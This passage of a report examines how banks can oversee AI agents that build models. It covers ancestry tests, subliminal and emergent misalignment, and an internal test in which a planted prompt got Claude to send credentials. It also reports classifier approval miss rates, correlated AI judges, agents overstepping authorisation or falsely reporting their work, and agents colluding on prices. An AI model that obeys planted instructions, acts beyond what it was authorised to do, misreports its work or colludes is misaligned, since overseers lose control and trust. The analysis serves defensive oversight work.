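For a bank, the main danger is a misleading test result. If the subagent trained the classifier on the 600 test footnotes, a catch rate of 95% is weak evidence of how well it will do on new ones. In this case provenance does predict behaviour, because the classifier will probably do worse in use than it did on the test.

### Tests of ancestry

A bank can also check a model's ancestry without relying on what anyone says about it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test that compares the weights of two models. Training starts from random weights, and traces of that starting point survive later fine-tuning. The test makes altered copies of one model, for example by reordering its internal units, which have no natural order. If the two models were unrelated, the original would be no more likely than any copy to closely resemble the other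 model. If the original resembles the other model much more closely than the copies do, the two models probably share a starting point.

With *T* copies, of which *k* are at least as similar to the other model as the original is, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *T*)

If none of 999 copies is as similar, *p* is 0.001, which means that unrelated models would produce such a result by chance at most 0.1% of the time. Across all 210 pairs of 21 open models, the test identified every related pair, and it still worked when one model had been heavily fine-tuned. Some other methods that compare weights are less robust. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two of them measured clearly lower similarity between a base model and some of its heavily fine-tuned descendants.

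If the bank rents a model and can't see its weights, it has to compare outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, measured how often two models predict the same next word or part of a word, and compared this with the rate for unrelated models. In tests on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the pairs the method identified as related actually were, and it found 80% to 90% of all related pairs.

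*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead. Historians of texts can tell that two manuscripts have a common ancestor if they share unusual copying errors, and *Stemma* applies the same idea to models. It selects questions on which the suspected ancestor confidently gives the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered, and it favours wrong answers that unrelated models rarely give. In one illustration, a fine-tuned model matched its ancestor's answers on 39 of 40 selected questions, while an unrelated model matched on only 10.

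Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma, a method for detecting whether two models are related, on 770 pairs of models. It detected 87.8% of the related pairs when set to wrongly flag 1% of the unrelated ones. In a separate test of models running with different prompts and settings, it detected 93.5%. The researchers assumed that nobody had altered a model to evade the test, which is reasonable when records are missing by accident but less so when an agent is hiding something.

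These error rates are good enough to check a stated ancestor, but not to search for an unknown one. Suppose the bank compares a model with 500 candidates, one of which is the true ancestor and the rest unrelated. It can expect about five false matches and has an 88% chance of matching the true ancestor, so only about 15% of the matches would be right.

An ancestry test would also have missed Kimi K2.5's substitution. The developer's tuned model descends from the base model the agent was supposed to use, so the test would have confirmed that the two were related. Comparing the hashes of the submitted files with those of published models would have been simpler and more effective, provided the agent had left the files unchanged.

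Stemma is also limited in the credit case because the footnote classifier outputs only yes or no and can't answer ordinary multiple-choice questions. The bank has the classifier's weights and can compare those instead. But shared weights show only which model the classifier started from, not that another model wrote 500 of its training examples.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Those examples could matter even if every one looks harmless. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits, an effect they call subliminal learning. The journal version is Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

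In their main experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any response that contained anything but numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the remaining responses. The student never saw the instruction about owls. It named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers found similar shifts for other animals and for trees. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction showed no comparable shift.

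The same thing happened with misalignment, a more worrying trait. Cloud and colleagues made a misaligned teacher by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also leads it to give harmful answers on other subjects. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output. Students trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of teachers that were not misaligned.

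They then repeated the experiment with the teacher's written reasoning on school mathematics problems, which is closer to the data that companies use. They discarded wrong answers and any reasoning that an AI judge rated as even slightly suspicious, which removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's output. About 8% of the student's answers were still misaligned, including some that recommended murder.

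Filtering failed because the signal apparently isn't in the meaning of the text. Neither people nor an AI judge could reliably find the trait in the filtered data. When the researchers put the owl teacher's numbers in a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model's preferences did not change. The numbers seem to affect a student by changing its weights, in a way that depends on its starting weights.

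Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this, and a simple case shows the idea. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*ₜ. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the outputs on some set of inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then change by about *J d*ₜ. If the student takes one training step to match those outputs, by reducing the squared difference, its weights change by

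*d*ₛ ≈ *η Jᵀ J d*ₜ

where *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together gives

*d*ₜ · *d*ₛ ≈ *η* |*J d*ₜ|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and moves at least partly in the same direction unless that change has no effect on these outputs. This holds for any inputs, including lists of numbers. Both models must have the same *J*, so they need the same starting weights. The theorem covers a single small step, so it doesn't show how strongly a trait will transfer over a full training run.

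The experiments mostly fit this explanation. Traits generally did not pass between different models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly have the same starting weights. Cloud and colleagues concluded that traits pass only when the student and teacher have the same base model or closely matched ones.

### How far the effect extends

Researchers have since disputed both when subliminal learning happens and whether it needs a shared base model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that it is a fragile side effect of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. In their experiments, it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. A student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% without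 them.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) agree in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that LoRA strengthens the effect, but they don't think LoRA causes it. LoRA has a setting called rank, which limits how many independent ways training can change each block of weights. After training on about 26,000 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a student at the lowest rank named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But penalties that kept the student close to its original weights also strengthened the effect, as did more varied data. Full training seems to need far more data before the trait appears.

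This is awkward for organisations that let agents train models, because many agents choose LoRA. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.3 Codex used it for nearly every task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro trained all the weights about two-thirds of the time. An agent that picks LoRA to save memory may also make it easier for hidden traits to transfer.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the shared-base condition directly, using families of small models whose developers had varied the starting weights and the order of the training data. They checked whether each student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparable control student did. The table gives their results for the Pythia models, most of which have 160 million weights.

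| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, at least for models this small, but it makes a great difference. Tang and colleagues also found transfer without LoRA. In the Pythia models, much of the signal came from how often the teacher used each number. When the researchers replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that had the same number frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained. In OLMo models, only 5% to 36% remained.

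Traits may pass between model families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher model that favored something, such as the United Kingdom, answered everyday questions. The researchers removed every answer that seemed to refer to the preference, but it still passed to student models from other families. Later work found subtle traces of the preference in the data, which people and AI judges could often spot. A good enough filter might therefore catch this kind of transfer, unlike transfer through numbers.

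If a bank is training a classifier on data written by another model, it should record whether the two share a base model. The risk of the classifier picking up the other model's traits would be highest if the subagent had a copy of the classifier's base model write the 500 footnotes. The subagent could reduce the risk by choosing a model from a different family, although invented footnotes are ordinary text and might still pass on some traits.

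Knowing the teacher isn't enough to predict what the student will learn. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that some animal preferences, such as those for raccoons and frogs, failed to transfer. Adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity also failed to induce these preferences, and how well this method induced a trait predicted how well the trait transferred. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits too, and that a related trait often increases more than the teacher's own. A record of the teacher could therefore warn a validator that the classifier might have picked up a trait, but it wouldn't show which one.

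These experiments mostly concern favourite animals and general misalignment. They don't test anything like a habit of overlooking guarantees to affiliates, which is what a lender would worry about. Reading the training data might not reveal that habit, so a bank would have to test the classifier for it on footnotes labelled by analysts.

### Side effects of narrow training

Fine-tuning can change behaviour it didn't target, which makes provenance less useful for prediction. The bank therefore can't safely assume that a fine-tuned model is its base model plus one new skill. The insecure-code teacher was fine-tuned only on programming data, but it became misaligned in conversations about other subjects. Betley and colleagues had discovered this effect, known as emergent misalignment, before the work on subliminal learning.

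Cloud and colleagues also trained a control teacher on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it for educational purposes. That model stayed aligned. A bill of materials that listed both datasets as "insecure code examples" would have made the two models look almost identical. The datasets differed in the apparent reason for writing the code, which a brief description would probably omit.

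Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers to the researchers' neutral questions. A bank therefore shouldn't assume that a well-behaved base model will stay well behaved after an agent fine-tunes it for a new use.

The likely harm depends on what the new model can do. A classifier that returns only yes or no has little opportunity to give harmful advice, so the bank should worry mainly about its mistakes. If the agent fine-tunes a model to run as a subagent with access to customer records, a change in the model's general behaviour could be much more serious.

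One proposed defence is to penalise the fine-tuned model when its outputs depart from the original model's. In work cited by Feng and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found that such a penalty kept misaligned behaviour within the area the training covered. But Feng and colleagues found that similar restraints strengthened subliminal learning. A bank that added a penalty to stop misaligned behaviour from spreading might therefore make subliminal learning worse, so it would need to test for both.

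### Text that loses its source

Prompts and memory files are easier to inspect than weights, but it is easier to lose track of where their contents came from. Suppose a subagent reads on the borrower's website that a guarantee to an affiliate has expired, and tells the credit agent only that "the guarantee has expired." The credit agent writes this in a memory file, and the next quarter a new subagent starts with it as background. The bank's agents now treat the borrower's own claim as established, which can happen without anyone lying.

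Anthropic describes how both steps can create security problems. A malicious instruction in a memory file comes back in every session, just as the mistaken note about pension footnotes would. Subagents can protect their parent by reading untrusted pages and returning only structured facts. But if the parent trusts a subagent's report more than the raw page because the report came from inside the system, an attacker who can influence the subagent gains that extra trust.

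The apparent author of a prompt may not have written it. In an internal test in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Along with routine steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A log would have correctly shown that the employee entered the prompt, and Claude had little reason to distrust it because it came from the employee.

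When staff later discussed the prompt in a Slack thread, somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They added a distinctive string of characters to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up. A bank could use similar markers to trace where text from a particular document ends up. This works when the text is copied, but a model that summarizes or rewrites a passage will usually leave the marker out.

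A more reliable method is to store the source alongside each claim. The subagent would report that the guarantee has expired "according to the borrower's website", with the address and date, and the harness would keep those details when the credit agent saved the claim to memory. Darapaneni and colleagues treat information as changing state when a system retrieves, infers, generates or remembers it, and argue that each change raises new questions about its accuracy and provenance. A memory entry should therefore also show whether the agent copied the claim or inferred it.

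Knowing the source is useful because it changes what a reader should do next. A lending analyst who sees that the borrower made the claim will ask for the signed release. The harness can preserve the page's address, but it can't easily check that the summary matches the page.

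## Whether approval still means something at machine speed

Approval, like a record of where a claim came from, is only useful if somebody has the time to check and the authority to act on what they find. Suppose the credit agent asks the loan officer for permission to run a command that trains the footnote classifier. To make a real decision, the officer needs to know what the command does and which data it uses, and needs the time and technical skill to notice a problem. The officer must also be able to refuse without, for example, leaving the lending committee with no report. If any of these is missing, the approval the bank records probably doesn't reflect much of a review.

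Competence is the easiest of these to overlook. Anthropic first relied on approval requests in Claude Code because most Claude Code users are developers, who can read a command and judge the risk. It doesn't expect this of people who use Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. When a decision needs expertise that the typical user lacks, Anthropic recommends that administrators set a fixed boundary instead. A loan officer is much closer to a Cowork user than to a developer.

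### What an approval rate can show

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each request as they saw more. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous. A user who reads every request and refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9% of them, and a user who reads nothing approves 100%, so the approval rate barely distinguishes the two. A rate of 93% is lower than the careful user's, presumably because people also refuse harmless requests when they want the agent to do something else.

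A better test is to plant a dangerous request among ordinary ones and see who refuses it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. An AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed only six that testers had refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

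Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Because they had less to lose than real users, the true catch rate may well be higher than 13.6%. The artificial setting less easily explains the decline over a session, since it was the same for early and late requests.

More encouragingly, users in the same data reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it begins, and people seem quite willing to disagree with one. Some rejections may only reflect taste, but users are at least reading the plans.

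Asking users for approval less often should also help. Anthropic found that running Claude Code in a sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%. A user would then answer 16 requests instead of 100, and could spend about six times as long on each.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. They have moved from checking each step to watching for problems. That is a reasonable way to supervise one agent, but Anthropic expects it to work much less well with several, and a loan officer can't watch twenty background subagents at once.

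Many users also let agents take some actions without asking. By June, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Approval rates don't count actions that ran without a request.

### Approval by classifier

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which a second AI model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Most interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode unless the user or organisation chooses otherwise, although the settings still use the name "default" for the mode that asks a person for approval.

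Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how auto mode decides what to allow. Claude Code allows file reads and most edits inside the project automatically. The classifier checks almost everything else, including shell commands, web requests and new subagents. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve a bad action, or the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might hide instructions. It does receive the project's instruction files, so a bank should control who and what can edit them.

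The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons at length about the same information in a second step. Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's sessions, 52 real "overeager" actions (in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised) and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
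|---|---|---|---|
| First step alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second step makes auto mode practical, because few people would tolerate an agent that was wrongly stopped once in every twelve actions, but it also lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% is imprecise because it is based on about nine misses out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%.

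In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic now requires a user's approval to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and each approval covers only one such action by default. Banks could usefully apply the same standard to people, since "improve the credit report" doesn't obviously authorise training a new model.

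Auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on the test. The AI safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode, and Anthropic reported that the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after it strengthened the system. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, published on besthub.dev, describes a test on ambiguous instructions in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions.

The classifier checks a subagent at three points. Before the subagent starts, the classifier reviews the task the parent wrote. This matters because the subagent receives the parent's prompt as though a user had written it, so any task looks authorised to the subagent. While the subagent works, the classifier applies the same rules to its actions as to the parent's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews what it did and what it reports. If the classifier finds a problem then, the parent still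 receives the report, with a warning at the top.

Anthropic's classifier also blocks some ways of escaping review. By default, Claude can't launch another agent that runs with neither human approval nor a sandbox, and it can't approve its own code changes. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is available, it blocks the action and Claude continues with the rest of the task.

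All of this concerns whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. The classifier would probably let the credit agent run its parser, and that would be the right decision even if the parser misread a column of figures.

### A thousand agents

Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 agents that each take 200 actions, and a person must decide whether to approve each action. At 30 seconds each, the 200,000 decisions would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a working year for one person. If the agents finish in an hour, the organisation would need about 1,670 people reviewing at the same time to keep up.

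Now suppose that 0.1% of the actions, or 200, are overeager. This rate is an assumption, since nobody has published a reliable figure. A classifier that misses 17% of them lets through

200 × 0.17 = 34

and, given how small Anthropic's test was, the number could be anywhere from about 18 to 60. The classifier also blocks 0.4% of the harmless actions, which is about 800. Careful people with enough time would do better than this. But if they caught only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, they would let 173 through after a year's work.

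Whether 34 is acceptable depends on the actions. Thirty-four unwanted edits to draft reports would be a nuisance, while a single deletion like the one at PocketOS could be a disaster. Anthropic advises against substituting auto mode for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

The credit agent is small by comparison. If its twenty subagents take 200 actions each, the loan officer has 4,000 decisions to make. Those decisions would take 33 hours, while the agent finishes the report in one hour.

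### Review of AI-written code

Software companies have the longest record of people approving what AI makes. Developers submit code as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

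Over ten months, pull requests per active developer at the company rose from about 21 a month to 44, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
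| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, but reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of close attention and to have given little of it to the additional work.

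The quality of the code doesn't seem to have collapsed. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers weren't unusually likely to fix bugs soon after merging AI-authored code. AI-authored changes also received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to get through review, so people hadn't stopped reading altogether. The reviews they gave up may not have been catching many serious faults, and the AI reviewers may have caught some of them.

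He and colleagues caution that reversals and quick fixes don't capture security holes, outages or code that becomes hard to maintain, and that the company may have used its AI label more often for safer changes. The evidence rules out a sudden drop in quality better than a slow one. This limitation matters more for a bank, because its lending mistakes can take years to show.

### What people complain about

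*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) looks at delegation from the user's side. It uses a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect. It reports 6,623 cases, sorted into 23 categories.

The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Another 13.0% of cases involved agents ignoring explicit instructions, and 10.3% involved agents giving a false account of what they had done. Users complained more than three times as often about agents that took serious actions without asking (4.2%) as about agents that asked too much (1.2%).

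In 11.5% of cases the agent departed from the expected course, often from a plan the user had approved. Approval means little when the agent then does something else, even if people read plans closely and reject many.

Only 0.6% of cases involved agents that started needless subagents or gave them too much access. But Reddit posts are a poor guide to frequency, and people can't complain about subagents they never noticed, so Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate written scenarios. The failures these users considered most serious tended to be the ones they thought hardest to notice, including bypassing security controls, acting without asking and unauthorised delegation. Each scenario type had only 14 to 17 raters, and the ratings are opinions rather than measurements of harm, but they suggest that a loan officer who waits for something to look wrong will mostly catch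 the less serious failures.

### Approving actions and approving components

Nearly all approvals in these products are for actions. Someone who approves an action hasn't necessarily approved, or even seen, the component behind it.

When Claude starts a subagent, Anthropic shows the user a row with the subagent's name and a short description, such as "Suggest code improvements". The prompt that the parent agent wrote is in the transcript, but few people will open it. If the credit agent did not mention in its prompt that the borrower is selling its property arm, the row would look the same. In auto mode, the classifier reads the task, but only to check whether it is dangerous, so it would not flag the omission.

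If a background subagent later needs permission, the request appears in the main session under that subagent's name. The user has to judge a step in a task whose instructions they haven't read. A lasting answer, such as permission for the rest of the session, also applies to the main agent, so the user may be approving more than they intended. A refusal stops only one action, and the subagent can look for another way to do the same thing.

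The problem is worse for the classifier, because the loan officer might see its training as a request to run one program. The bank learns nothing from that approval about the 500 invented footnotes in the training data or how the finished classifier performs.

Yet approving components could take people much less time than approving actions. The credit agent makes 42 components but may take 4,000 actions. If its twenty prompts average 300 words, the loan officer could read them all in about 25 minutes. The officer knows the borrower, so they could notice that no prompt mentions the property arm, even if they don't understand code. Better still, the agent could first present a one-page plan of its twenty investigations, since people evidently do engage with plans. Mittal and colleagues similarly recommend that software show users how an agent has interpreted a task before it starts, and then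 organise its actions by goal instead of in one long log.

The loan officer would need test results to approve the parser or the classifier, because reading them isn't enough, and somebody else would have to produce those results. The harness would also have to ensure that the subagents receive the prompts the officer read. Otherwise the bank would have the same problem as the Reddit users whose agents abandoned the plan.

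### Sampling, delays and exceptions

An organisation that can't review every action in advance can review a random sample afterwards. In the example of 200,000 actions, people could examine 1% of them for five minutes each in about 167 hours, a tenth of the time needed to glance at all 200,000. But the sample would have only a 29% chance of including at least one of the 34 overeager actions that the classifier missed. Sampling can estimate how often things go wrong, but it is a poor way to stop any particular mistake.

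Delays suit the opposite case, where mistakes are rare but permanent. PocketOS lost its database and backup in nine seconds, too quickly for a reviewer to step in. If the hosting provider had kept deleted data for a day, the company could have recovered it. A bank could also delay releasing a credit report, or hold new memory notes until somebody has read them. A delay holds up little work if the bank uses it only for steps it can't undo. It is useless if nobody checks what is waiting, and people will stop checking if the queue grows too long.

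Under approval by exception, software handles routine actions and sends unusual ones to a person. In the example, the classifier would block about 970 actions, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take people about 80 hours. Roughly one in six of the blocked actions would be overeager, compared with one in a thousand before filtering, so reviewers would find overeager actions often enough to have a reason to stay alert. Reviewing the blocked actions seems the best use of their time, though they would never see the 34 overeager actions that the classifier had allowed.

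The bank can partly cover that gap by requiring a person to approve certain actions every time. Anthropic's Claude Code lets an organisation write "ask" rules, which require approval even in auto mode. These rules match the text of a command, so they can miss the same action written another way. For releasing a report or loading a newly trained model, the bank would do better to put the approval check in the service that performs the step.

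A bank can measure whether its reviewers are still paying attention by using the method from Anthropic's experiment. It could occasionally plant a bad request among the real ones, such as a classifier whose training data includes the test footnotes, and block it automatically if a reviewer approves it. If reviewers catch most of the planted requests in the morning but few by late afternoon, the bank is sending them too many requests to review.

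## Whether one AI can check what another has made

If people can properly test only a few of the 42 components behind each credit report, even when they use their attention well, AI models will have to test the rest. An AI checker has no financial incentive to approve a component, but it may have been trained on much the same text as the model that built it. It may therefore miss the same faults, and a second checker may miss them too.

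Suppose two checkers each miss a share *m* of faults, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checkers miss exactly the same faults. The share of faults that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

If each misses 10% and the misses are independent, they jointly miss 1%. If the correlation is 0.6, they miss

0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064

or 6.4%. Out of 1,000 faults, one checker lets 100 through. Adding the second brings this down to 10 in the first case but only to 64 in the other.

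Adding more checkers doesn't solve the problem if some faults are invisible to all of them. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives a formula for the limit. If a share *p* of components is sound to begin with, and the checkers can never catch a share *b* of the faulty ones, then the sound share of what passes can't rise above

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

With 90% of components sound and a fifth of the faulty ones invisible, the limit is about 97.8%, however many checks the bank runs.

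### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers adjusted for shared companies and designs. A bank that upgrades both its builder and its checker may therefore get fewer mistakes, but the two may share a larger proportion of them.

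The 60% measures how alike two models' mistakes are when both are wrong, not how often they go wrong together, so it isn't a value of *ρ*. This figure matters most for a checker that works out its own answer and compares it with the builder's, because it will approve a wrong answer if it has made the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on a measure that is closer to *ρ*. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will, by chance alone, be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If the actual figure is 92.8%, their similarity beyond chance is

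(0.928 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.6

These numbers match the two checkers that jointly miss 6.4%. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers.

Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions and on models that are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, as judges that pick the better of two responses. They convert correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

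*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The table gives their results on 400 pairs of responses.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven of these models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

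GPT, Claude and Grok were the most accurate group, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, judges with a correlation of 0.56 can't be worth more than 1.8 independent ones, however many are used. Using models from several companies hardly helped, because the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of the three Gemini models. On a second set of responses, which tested judgements about safety, GPT, Claude and Grok averaged 71%, but their majority vote scored 68%.

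Voting has also failed in law, a field closer to lending. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models also tend to make similar forecasting errors, which matters for the subagent that projects the borrower's cash flow. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

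None of these tests involved finding a fault in a prompt or a classifier. They give a bank good reason to doubt that its checkers are independent, but the bank would have to measure the correlation for its own components.

### Judges that favour similar work

Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to mark other models' written answers without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, but the experiment doesn't establish that similarity causes the higher marks.

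Shared mistakes can produce this result without any favouritism. Suppose a judge that is right 90% of the time marks yes-or-no classifiers by comparing their answers with its own. A classifier that is also right 90% of the time, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the judge's, scores 92.8%. One that is right 99% of the time scores at most 91%, because it disagrees with the judge on nearly everything the judge gets wrong. The bank would therefore pick the less accurate classifier. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

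Earlier studies cited by Goel and colleagues found that models can also favour their own output. A person's work may well be better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Tasks in this series include graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

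These findings are a good reason not to let the credit agent choose between its own summary and an analyst's. They are weaker evidence about a checker that applies a fixed pass mark to another model's classifier, because taste matters less in that task.

An agent's account of its own success deserves similar caution. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

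### Groups of agents

Experiments with groups of Claude agents, described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), give mixed support for the idea that a bank's agents would do better by discussing what they find.

In one case, 30 agents running the same model started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave the same name, "mvp-game-loop", to their branch (a separate line of work on the code). Twenty validators with the same model and instructions might also choose the same tests. But no branch name is wrong, so the result doesn't show that the validators would miss the same faults. Anthropic also expects agents with different backgrounds to vary more.

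Another experiment gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts shared by all four agents pointed to the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that, when pooled, favoured the better one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

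In the credit case, one validator might see the affiliate guarantee in a filing while three others see nothing unusual, and the group might then approve the report. The agents in the experiment struggled to share and weigh evidence, so the result gives little reason to doubt a single validator that has all of it. A bank could give one validator all the evidence, or have each validator record its findings before any discussion.

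Anthropic also had three to eight agents compete to sell goods and told them to maximise their own profits. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny using a public list. This suggests that blocking messages between a builder and a checker won't stop them from colluding if both benefit from it. The experiment isn't evidence that validators collude, because these agents profited from colluding, whereas a validator gains nothing from passing a bad classifier unless somebody rewards it for approvals.

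The most encouraging result came from 45 agents that looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and built their own tools, while a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. Using the Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately.

The comparison favors the group, which used about four times as many tokens. The separate agents had also been directed to the core code, while roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token.

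Agents can therefore find many faults that look real in work they didn't make, which is a large part of validation. The share they miss is unknown, because nobody knows how many flaws the software contains. The group appears to have missed at least nine, since only 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found were also on its list. An AI also decided which flaws counted, so the totals depend partly on the kind of judgement that a bank would want to test.

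### One crew that builds and another that validates

In *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services*, Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025), researchers from the card company Discover, set up one crew of agents to develop financial models and another to validate them, similar to a bank's separate development and validation departments. In the validating crew, separate agents compared the documentation with a modelling guide, retrained the model, examined which of its inputs mattered most and tested it on altered data. A judge agent then reviewed their work.

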